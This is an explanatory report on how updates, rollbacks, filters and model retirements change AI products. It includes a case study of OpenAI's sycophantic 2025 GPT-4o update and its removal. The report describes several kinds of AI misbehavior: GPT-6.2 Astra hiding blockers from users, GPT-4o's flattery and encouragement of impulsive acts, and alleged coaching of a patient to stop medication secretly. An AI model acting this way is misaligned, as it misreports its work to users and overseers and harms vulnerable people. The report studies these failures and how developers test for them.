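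Canesse and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion weights. The trade-off remained, but the methods ranked differently. With AST, the most damaging method on the small models, Scout still answered 94.5% of harmless neighbors, although it refused only 62.5% of harmful prompts. AlphaSteer, the gentlest on average on the small models, was the most damaging on Scout, which answered only 74.8% of harmless neighbors. A developer who used the small models to choose the gentlest method would have chosen the wrong one for Scout.

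There is better evidence that training fixes carry over to larger models. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found for small models still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a further trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, bringing it close to the released model's scores on the same ten faults. This shows that the approach can work on a leading commercial model, but it provides little evidence about faults outside those ten.

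Commercial products also use several safeguards at once. OpenAI serves two GPT-5.6 models with classifiers that read the model's activations and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards hinder some harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Damage from a repair could therefore be smaller in the finished product than in the model alone, or larger if several safeguards block the same harmless requests. Only the developer can test each part separately, so outsiders usually have to compare whole versions and count negative flips, the test items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

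### Instructions in one product

In 2025, OpenAI made an emergency edit to ChatGPT's system prompt. It again used added instructions as a quick fix for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. In two of the company's tests, the model failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". A user who isn't told about the missing file may think the work is complete.

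According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions. It is unclear whether API customers get the same fix or have to write their own instructions.

A developer can sometimes turn an instruction into a lasting repair. Kutasov and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4, reducing misbehavior from 15% to 3%. They generated better answers by adding instructions about ethics to the system prompt, then trained the model on those answers with the instructions removed. The model learned to answer that way without being told to. OpenAI could in principle do the same with its Codex instructions.

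### Releasing a new filter

A bad update to a filter can break customers' products. Attacks are rare in normal traffic, so a filter with even a small error rate can block more harmless messages than attacks. Suppose one million messages include 100 attacks, and a new filter catches 90% of the attacks but also blocks 0.1% of the harmless messages. It would stop 90 attacks and about 1,000 harmless messages.

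*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the networking company Cisco tries to keep a fix from breaking something else. Cisco never edits a filter that is already in use. It runs each new version alongside the old one, first on a large collection of stored prompts. Staff look at the prompts on which the two versions disagree and correct any systematic errors.

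The new version then runs in "shadow mode" in the live service, where staff can see what it would have blocked while the old filter still makes the decisions. If the results are good enough, Cisco moves customers over gradually and keeps the old version available so it can switch back at once. The whole process takes days to weeks for a filter based on machine learning. Simple rules that look for particular text go through a shorter process because their effects are easier to predict.

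As a warning, Swanda and colleagues cite the July 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers around the world. They don't say how many bad releases Cisco's own procedure has caught.

Shadow mode suits filters because a filter either blocks a message or doesn't, which makes its decisions simple to compare. Running a second chatbot silently would show how its answers differ, but not how users would react to them. It would also cost a lot more, since the company would have to generate every answer twice.

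### One failure at a time?

Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* that developers should stop relying on narrow repairs, which may generalize badly. Their main example is a driving system that hit a parked fire truck in 2023 and, two years later, failed near a parked school bus. They infer that its maker had fixed the fire truck case without fixing the general problem of emergency and service vehicles stopped in traffic. That is plausible, but they have no direct evidence of what the maker changed.

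They support the argument with a simple mathematical model. A system has M hidden failures, which fall into K equal groups with a common cause. In each round, users run into one of the M situations at random. If it still causes a failure, the developer can try to fix that failure alone, which works with probability p, or the whole group, which works with a lower probability q. The expected number of rounds needed to fix everything is:

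one at a time: (M/p)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)

by group: (K/q)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

Suppose a model has 1,000 failures in 50 groups, and a fix for one failure works 90% of the time, while a fix for a whole group works only 30% of the time. Fixing failures one at a time takes about 8,300 rounds, while fixing them by group takes about 750. Most of the difference comes from waiting for rare failures to appear. When only one of the 1,000 is left, finding and fixing it takes another 1,100 rounds on average. A group fix may remove that failure before anyone has seen it.

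The model does not account for fixes that break other things. If broad fixes do more damage than narrow ones, the advantage of working by group will be smaller in a live service. The model also treats all failures as equally common and equally harmful. In a live service, the most common failures tend to appear first, so fixing them one at a time may prevent most of the harm long before the list is complete.

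Chang and colleagues propose that developers start by using written requirements to map everything the system needs to handle, then place each reported failure on that map. They list open problems in building and using such a map. Official handbooks provide a starting point for driving, but a general chatbot has no comparable handbook, and its failures may be harder to group. If every failure has its own cause, the formulas show no advantage in handling failures by group.

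Chang and colleagues accept that people may be harmed while the developer looks for a general solution, and they agree that urgent failures need a targeted fix immediately. But they object to making such fixes the main way of maintaining a system. Kutasov and colleagues similarly consider it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak, but not against a behavior that is a symptom of a broader problem.

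Developers can also use a quick fix first and a general one later. When Cisco's analysts find a new attack on language models, they can write a text rule that blocks it while they work on the general fix. They then apply the attack's technique to many other harmful requests and use the results to retrain the machine learning filter, which can catch versions of the attack that the rule would miss.

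## Comparisons of model versions: what changes for products built on them

When fixing a flaw requires retraining, downstream developers get the fix in a new version of the model, along with everything else that changed in training. Even a version that is better overall usually gets some things wrong that the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from Alibaba's Qwen models. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

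This is a negative flip. Sheng and Lu measure how often an update causes one with the negative flip rate:

negative flips / items the old version got right

Suppose the old version answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 730. The new version may have fixed 100 answers and broken 70. Its score rises by three points, but the negative flip rate is 70/700, or 10%. A product whose users mostly ask questions like those 70 gets worse. (Some researchers divide by all the questions instead, which would give 7%.)

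### Changed behavior and lost ability

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The usual objection is that they measured a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. A model may be as capable as before but present its answer in a way that the test marks wrong. The objection matters for judging whether a model has become less capable, but either kind of change can break a downstream developer's product.

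Chen, Zaharia and Zou also asked the same version the same questions again, and reported that its answers differed between runs at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Some negative flips are therefore due to chance. If two versions each answer a question correctly 70% of the time, asking each of them once has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of producing a negative flip. Asking only once can also miss a real regression. If the success rate on a question falls from 90% to 60%, one answer from each version will show a negative flip only 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4).

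### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

To separate real changes from chance, a tester has to ask each question many times. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, did this in July and August 2026 with three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 900 items from public tests: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 prompts that test whether a model follows exact instructions. Each model answered every item 50 times, giving 135,000 answers. For each item, the requests differed only in the model's name, as they would if a downstream developer switched models and changed nothing else.

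For each item, Xu and Wu compared the two versions' numbers of correct answers using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the versions were equally good. Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, so they applied a correction meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the items flagged. They also required the success rate to move by at least 20 percentage points. A drop from 45 correct answers out of 50 to 30 would count as a reliable regression, but a drop from 45 to 38 would not.

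They then checked the whole procedure on shuffled data. For each item, they pooled the 100 answers from two versions, split them at random into two groups of 50, and reran the analysis. They did this 1,000 times. Any change found in shuffled data is a false alarm, and in every comparison at least 95% of the shuffles produced none.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in score (points) | Items reliably improved | Items reliably regressed |
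|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
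| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The third row compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, whose instruction-following score was 1.9 points higher, at 64.6%. Performance reliably improved on 34 of the 300 prompts, reliably regressed on 25, and stayed practically the same on 167. The evidence on the remaining 74 was inconclusive. A developer who looked only at the score would have seen a small gain and missed that performance had changed substantially on about one prompt in five.

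Every comparison contains both improvements and regressions. Changes from successive upgrades can also partly cancel out. In mathematics, 23% of items changed reliably in the first upgrade and 24% in the second, but only 15% differed between GPT-5.4 and Sol, so a developer who skipped GPT-5.5 would have had fewer changes to deal with. Skipping it would not have helped in the same way with instructions, where 24% of items differed between GPT-5.4 and Sol, compared with about 20% in each upgrade.

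Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, because a test that every version always passes can't reveal a change. A product with easier tasks would probably have fewer regressions. The study also covers only one company's models.

A test with one answer per question would have done badly on the same data. There were 202 reliable regressions across the nine comparisons, but when Xu and Wu drew one answer per model at random, only 87 of them appeared as negative flips. The single answers also produced 88 other negative flips. Eight were on items that had reliably improved, 26 were on items that were practically unchanged, and 54 were on inconclusive items, so some of those 54 may reflect smaller but real regressions.

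An upgrade can also change a product's running costs. On the instruction prompts, Sol used 36% more tokens per request than GPT-5.5, and API customers typically pay by the token. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that before Sol's launch the team had focused on average and median usage and had missed cases in which usage was much higher.

### Right answer, wrong format

Instruction-following scores fell from 64.6% for GPT-5.5 to 60.7% for Sol when the test's official checker scored answers strictly. Under the checker's loose scoring, which ignores a fixed set of superficial formatting differences, the score fell by only 0.04 points and stayed at about 69.7%. Answers that failed only because of their format rose from 771 to 1,352 out of 15,000.

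A person reading those answers might not notice any difference, but software that reads them could fail. Suppose a booking system asks the model for a date in the form 2026-12-05 and nothing else. If the new version replies with a full sentence containing the right date, the system may reject the answer or record the wrong thing, even though the model hasn't lost any ability. The booking system's developer could make its software accept more variations, so that the upgrade causes fewer failures.

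### Two prompts, opposite results

The same upgrade can help one product and harm another. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied models that grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They compared grades from successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama with human grades. One prompt asked for a grade directly, while the other had the model work through a list of questions about the passage.

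When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, agreement with the human grades on one dataset fell from 56% to 36% with the direct prompt but rose from 39% to 45% with the list of questions. A developer whose product used one prompt could not have predicted the effect of the change from the results with the other.

Small updates can be much less disruptive. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of the direct prompt's grades regressed. However, the study's main results come from one grade per passage and version. When Yu and colleagues repeated part of the Gemini experiment three times, the total scores barely moved, but individual grades could still have changed between runs.

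### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A product can also depend on behavior that its developer never asked for. The developer of a travel assistant may use the system prompt to tell the model to be friendly and to avoid handling payments, without asking it to mention visas. If the model mentions them anyway, the developer may never notice that the product relies on this behavior.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested 60 plausible requirements for three products: a travel adviser, a tool that explains code and a tool that writes product descriptions. They built prompts that stated some requirements and left out others, then measured how often the models met each one. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

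Models were less likely to keep meeting a requirement after an update if the prompt didn't state it. In a comparison of three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, the rate at which the model met an unstated requirement fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as for a stated one. For example, between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this.

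The models followed instructions less reliably as the list of requirements in the prompt grew, which limits the obvious solution of writing them all down. Newer models can probably handle longer lists. Developers can also test for requirements they leave out of the prompt, though someone has to think of them first. Complaints after earlier updates are a good place to find them.

### Predicting or preventing regressions

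If developers could tell which requests a new version was likely to handle worse, they could send those to the old version or to a person. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using multiple-choice, mathematics and programming tests. They tested the new version's confidence in its answer and several measures of how much the two versions' internal states or output probabilities differed. No single sign worked best for every task or every update. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparisons between the versions were more often useful for programming and harder mathematics.

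Even the good results were hard to use. On one multiple-choice test, the new version's confidence ranked a random negative flip as riskier than a random other question 82–85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But this counted only questions that the old version had answered correctly, and the operator of a live service doesn't know which those are. When Sheng and Lu included all questions, the figure fell to 59–63%.

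They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version, which helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. One of the three cases they describe showed a clear net gain of 1.8 points, or about three problems, on a test of 164 programming problems. However, the researchers had chosen the warning sign after seeing the results. Many of the signs require access to the model's internals, which API customers don't have, so most of these customers have to rely on testing for now.

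The model's developer can try to prevent negative flips during training. Earlier methods include training the new version partly to imitate the old one's outputs and combining several models, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). *RAGFlip* (2026) reports that Schumann and colleagues (2024) proposed blending the weights of the old and new versions. For language models, Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) developed MUSCLE, which trains an adapter to make the new version more compatible with the old one. These methods could conflict with a repair, because a new version that imitates the old one too closely may copy the flaw the update was supposed to remove.

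### Rollback causes regressions too

A rollback can break more than the upgrade did, because it discards the upgrade's improvements. In Xu and Wu's comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the upgrade made results reliably worse on 8.3% of the instruction prompts, while returning to GPT-5.4 would make them reliably worse on 11.3%.

Yu and colleagues found a larger difference with Meta's Llama models. Upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 caused regressions in 6.7% of grades, while going back caused them in 21.8%. These appear to be shares of all grades, since the gap of about 15 points matches Llama 3.1's overall gain in accuracy. By this measure, going back always causes more regressions than the upgrade if the upgrade raised the overall score, and fewer if the upgrade lowered it. Going back from GPT-5 Mini to GPT-4o Mini with the direct prompt would therefore have restored many more correct grades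 than it lost.

Yu and colleagues wrote about customers who return to an older model to save money, but the same calculation applies to an emergency rollback. The developer may reasonably accept many small regressions to remove one dangerous flaw. It still has to test the rollback as it would test an upgrade, particularly if customers have rewritten their prompts for the newer version. None of these studies measured how much more a rollback disrupts those customers, because they kept the prompts fixed.

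### Snapshots and retirement dates

A snapshot lets a downstream developer decide when to deal with these changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that developers treat a new model like any other software update and automatically block it until it passes compatibility tests. These could include running each of the product's most important requests many times and checking that the product's software can read the answers.

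The developer can't postpone the change forever, because providers retire old snapshots. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice for publicly released models, while OpenAI usually gives six months. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it shut the model down on November 30. Requests to a retired model fail, so a product that hasn't switched stops working.

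A model's retirement date can depend on where the customer buys it. Amazon Bedrock sets its own schedule for Claude models. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that Claude 3 Haiku left Anthropic's API on April 20, 2026, while Bedrock listed it until September 10. If a model has a flaw, some products could keep it for months after others have lost it.

Retiring a model eventually means its users no longer face its flaws, but they may have to skip several versions at once. For example, OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol to customers whose GPT-5 snapshot shuts down in December 2026. It advises them to run typical requests on both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. Customers need to do this while the old model still works and save its answers, because after the shutdown they can't repeat the comparison and, in most cases, can't return to the old model.

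### Silent changes

All of this testing depends on customers knowing when a model has changed. Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent if it noticeably affects users and the provider doesn't disclose it. The cause could be new weights or a new filter, system prompt or routing rule.

In a comparison of what nine model developers publish about their APIs, all nine offer versioned names, but only five document a snapshot that customers can pin, and only two publish a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it changed through ten publicly documented releases. A customer who didn't read the release notes could have missed those changes.

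None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one that was safety-tested. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, doesn't name the dated snapshot that the company tested. Stronger proof is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents, so customers can check that they are using the same version as before.

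Without such proof, a customer may rely on an old test result that no longer applies. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that nothing in the result shows that it has expired. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

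Outsiders can detect some changes cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first words or parts of words in the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers looked for a lasting shift in their averages. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year.

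Researchers monitored 189 API services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were among OpenAI's 19 services. Almost all were in models with published weights, where a customer might expect the provider to keep running the same files. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, although one said it made changes regularly.

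Many services don't reveal these probabilities, so a later method uses only the text of the answers. It searches for prompts where two possible first words are almost tied. With randomness set to its minimum, even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the words stops appearing. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 services this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched an entry in the changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a different, larger one.

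The researchers monitored only inexpensive services, and the method may be hard to use on leading models because it depends on the temperature setting, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't let customers adjust and which Anthropic removed from its API in October 2026. An alarm also doesn't show what changed or whether it matters, since a change of hardware can shift the answers too. Customers who get an alarm still have to rerun their own tests, and they can't keep using the earlier version if the provider changed it under the same name.

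## The developer's record: GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025–2026

People who use the ChatGPT app can't pin a snapshot or run regression tests, so they depend on OpenAI to notice when a change has made the model worse. GPT-4o is an unusually well documented example of this. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. In 2025 OpenAI released a bad update to GPT-4o and rolled it back. Later that year it removed the whole model, then restored it for paying users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

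OpenAI published a post-mortem of the bad update, explaining what went wrong, why, and what would change. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gave a second account in The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. The two accounts mostly agree but differ on how clearly OpenAI's staff had warned the company.

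### How good changes added up to a bad update

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning flattering and too ready to agree. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. OpenAI also found more worrying behavior, such as fueling users' anger and encouraging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI combines several reward signals in training. One might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, and training favors the answers with the best combined scores. A signal can therefore lose influence, even if no one changes it, when OpenAI adds other signals that favor different answers.

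The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the primary signal scores a frank answer 10 points higher than a flattering one. The developer then makes three changes that each favor the flattering answer by 4 points. Any one change would leave the frank answer 6 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 2 points ahead, so training starts to make flattery more likely.

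OpenAI tests many small changes separately before combining them in one model, and in this case each had looked beneficial. Only tests of the combined model could have revealed the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that the teams investigating the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

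### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI ran four main kinds of checks on the combined model. Its automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, including users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so the problem was already known and could be measured.

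The safety tests could block a release, but they concentrated on harm malicious users might do with the model's help, and also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. A sycophantic model can harm someone who has no bad intentions and asks ordinary-looking questions, for example by agreeing with a false belief day after day.

The small user trial, an A/B test, measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. Participants seemed to like the update, but this was weak evidence that it was good, because OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings in training. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in a trial that measured approval. A larger trial would probably have given the same misleading result with more statistical confidence.

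According to four employees, people who tried the winning version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back every day. That measure doesn't distinguish people who return because ChatGPT is useful from people who are becoming dependent on it.

According to OpenAI, only the expert testers noticed that something was wrong. Some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. However, employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to flatter users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

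Both accounts could be true if the team's discussion never became part of the formal test results, but they suggest different remedies. If nobody had identified the problem, OpenAI mainly needed better tests. If a team had identified it and lost the argument, OpenAI also needed to change who could stop a release. The company accepts that it was wrong to choose the positive trial results over its testers' doubts.

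### The rollback restored a version with the same flaw

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, edited the system prompt late on April 27, and began the day-long rollback on April 28, so some users could have had the faulty version for around five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI restored GG, the version released in late March, and described it as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also too flattering. Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were sycophantic. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

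Signs of trouble appeared before the April update. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no human had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked staff to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

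The quick rollback therefore dealt with only the worst part of the problem. GPT-4o remained the default until August 7, more than four months after GG's release. If it stayed about as sycophantic as GG throughout, people were exposed to the milder flaw for roughly 25 times as long as they were to HH. HH would then have done more harm overall only if it did more than about 25 times as much harm per day.

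### Two explanations and a list of promises

OpenAI published a short first explanation in the week of the rollback. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and considered too little how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to refine its training and system prompts, add safeguards for honesty, let more users test updates before release, expand its evaluations and offer a choice of personalities. The explanation did not mention the new reward signal, the successful trial or the testers' doubts.

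The fuller post-mortem of May 2 covered all three. Simon Willison, a programmer who had criticized the first post as "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. It was more useful to other developers, who could check whether their own tests had the same gaps. In it, OpenAI promised to:

- include sycophancy tests in its release process;
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good;
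- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes invite volunteers to try an early "alpha" version;
- improve its automated tests and user trials, including tests of whether models follow its published principles;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

There is good evidence that OpenAI kept the first promise, at least for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists reduced sycophancy among the model's significant advances. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the scores on a fixed set of test conversations, which were 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early trials with real users, which it had not done in the April trial, and found it was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

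Later in 2025, OpenAI extended its tests to emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 3 update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI prepared the update with more than 170 mental health experts and, by its own measurements, reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. Language models graded the addendum's safety tests, so those results depend partly on how accurately the graders identify bad answers.

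OpenAI has also announced some small changes. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a user's post on its forum, quotes an announcement that subtle changes would make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. This gave users more information than they got in April, though the quoted announcement lists no known limitations. The user was about to release a product using GPT-5 and wanted to know whether the change also affected the API.

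It is much harder to check whether OpenAI now blocks releases because of a model's behavior, since the public would probably never hear about an update it held back. OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 even though its own tests had shown an increase in blocker deception. That may have been a reasonable decision, but users can't tell how bad a result would have to be for OpenAI to delay a model.

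Commercial pressure could also weaken these promises. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees in October 2025 that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Use had also risen with the updates that made GPT-4o sycophantic, so a release process that rewards growth needs a separate check on why people return.

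### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. During the launch demonstration, the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Within hours, people were protesting on social media under #keep4o. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and brought the model back as an option for paying subscribers. The company later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

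In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to other models, whichever model the user had chosen, including GPT-4o. Turley confirmed late that month that the switch could happen mid-conversation. The switching let OpenAI keep GPT-4o available while using it less in conversations where its flaws seemed most dangerous.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. Users got 15 days' notice, while OpenAI usually promises API customers six months. OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered a warmer style and more control over personality. It did not give safety as a reason in the announcement.

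ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so the 0.1% figure could mean hundreds of thousands of people. If OpenAI counted all users, including free users who couldn't choose GPT-4o, the share among people who had the option would have been higher.

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, some business and education customers had until April 3, 2026, longer than other users, to keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. Users could continue existing conversations, but the replies would come from a newer model.

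The API was only a partial alternative, even for people with the skills to use it. On February 17, OpenAI removed the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest", which pointed to the version used in ChatGPT. Wu notes that the newest dated snapshot was from November 2024, so it lacked the later changes that many users had become used to. Shortly before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to build their own replacements. In October 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would remove GPT-4o snapshots from the API too.

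### What the protesters wanted

Two studies of the protest used posts on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, published between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and labeled what it expressed.

About 27% of the posts showed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, such as by calling it a friend. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, and 6% showed both. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Another credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression. More than half of the posts received none of the study's ten labels, so these percentages don't show how the protesters divide into emotional and practical users.

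Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned disappointment into protest. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights or fair treatment, compared with 14.9% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest words, such as "forced", 51.6% did. Posts about lost choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or attachment. However, Lai counted words about choice and consent as language of rights, so some connection was likely. The data can't show that giving people a choice would have prevented the protest.

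Wu covered a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted them using categories that Wu had defined. After Wu excluded posts that were too unclear, 57,419 remained. About 40% of these gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. A post could have up to two reasons, and the most common were:

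| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of the answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Nearly half of the posts made a specific demand. The most common, in 46% of those posts, was for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, followed by keeping or restoring access, at 42%. About 21% objected to changes in how the model behaved, including the automatic switching of sensitive conversations. Only 12% called for a fairer transition, with more notice or better replacements, and about 1% called for compensation or another specific remedy. A longer notice period might therefore have satisfied only some of the protesters.

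The classifications are uncertain. Wu has so far checked those for reasons but not those for demands, using a sample of 200 posts that one person and five models labeled independently. For the six reasons in the table, agreement between the person and the models' majority ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Both studies selected people who posted under a protest hashtag, some of them many times. The results are good evidence of what vocal opponents cared about, but not of how most GPT-4o users felt. Neither study measured whether losing the model damaged anyone's health. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment, not a rational judgment about lost abilities. The posts suggest this is too simple, since many people complained about work, quality or the way OpenAI made the decision.

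### Harm from keeping the model and harm from removing it

The case for removing GPT-4o rests partly on the mental health crises some of its users had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases in which people had such crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. Reporters looked for such cases, so the count is weak evidence of how common they were, and in any one case the person might have become ill without ChatGPT.

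Several families have sued OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued that August for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. They argue that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm as it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In a case from October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan allege that before their daughter died, GPT-4o made a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026).

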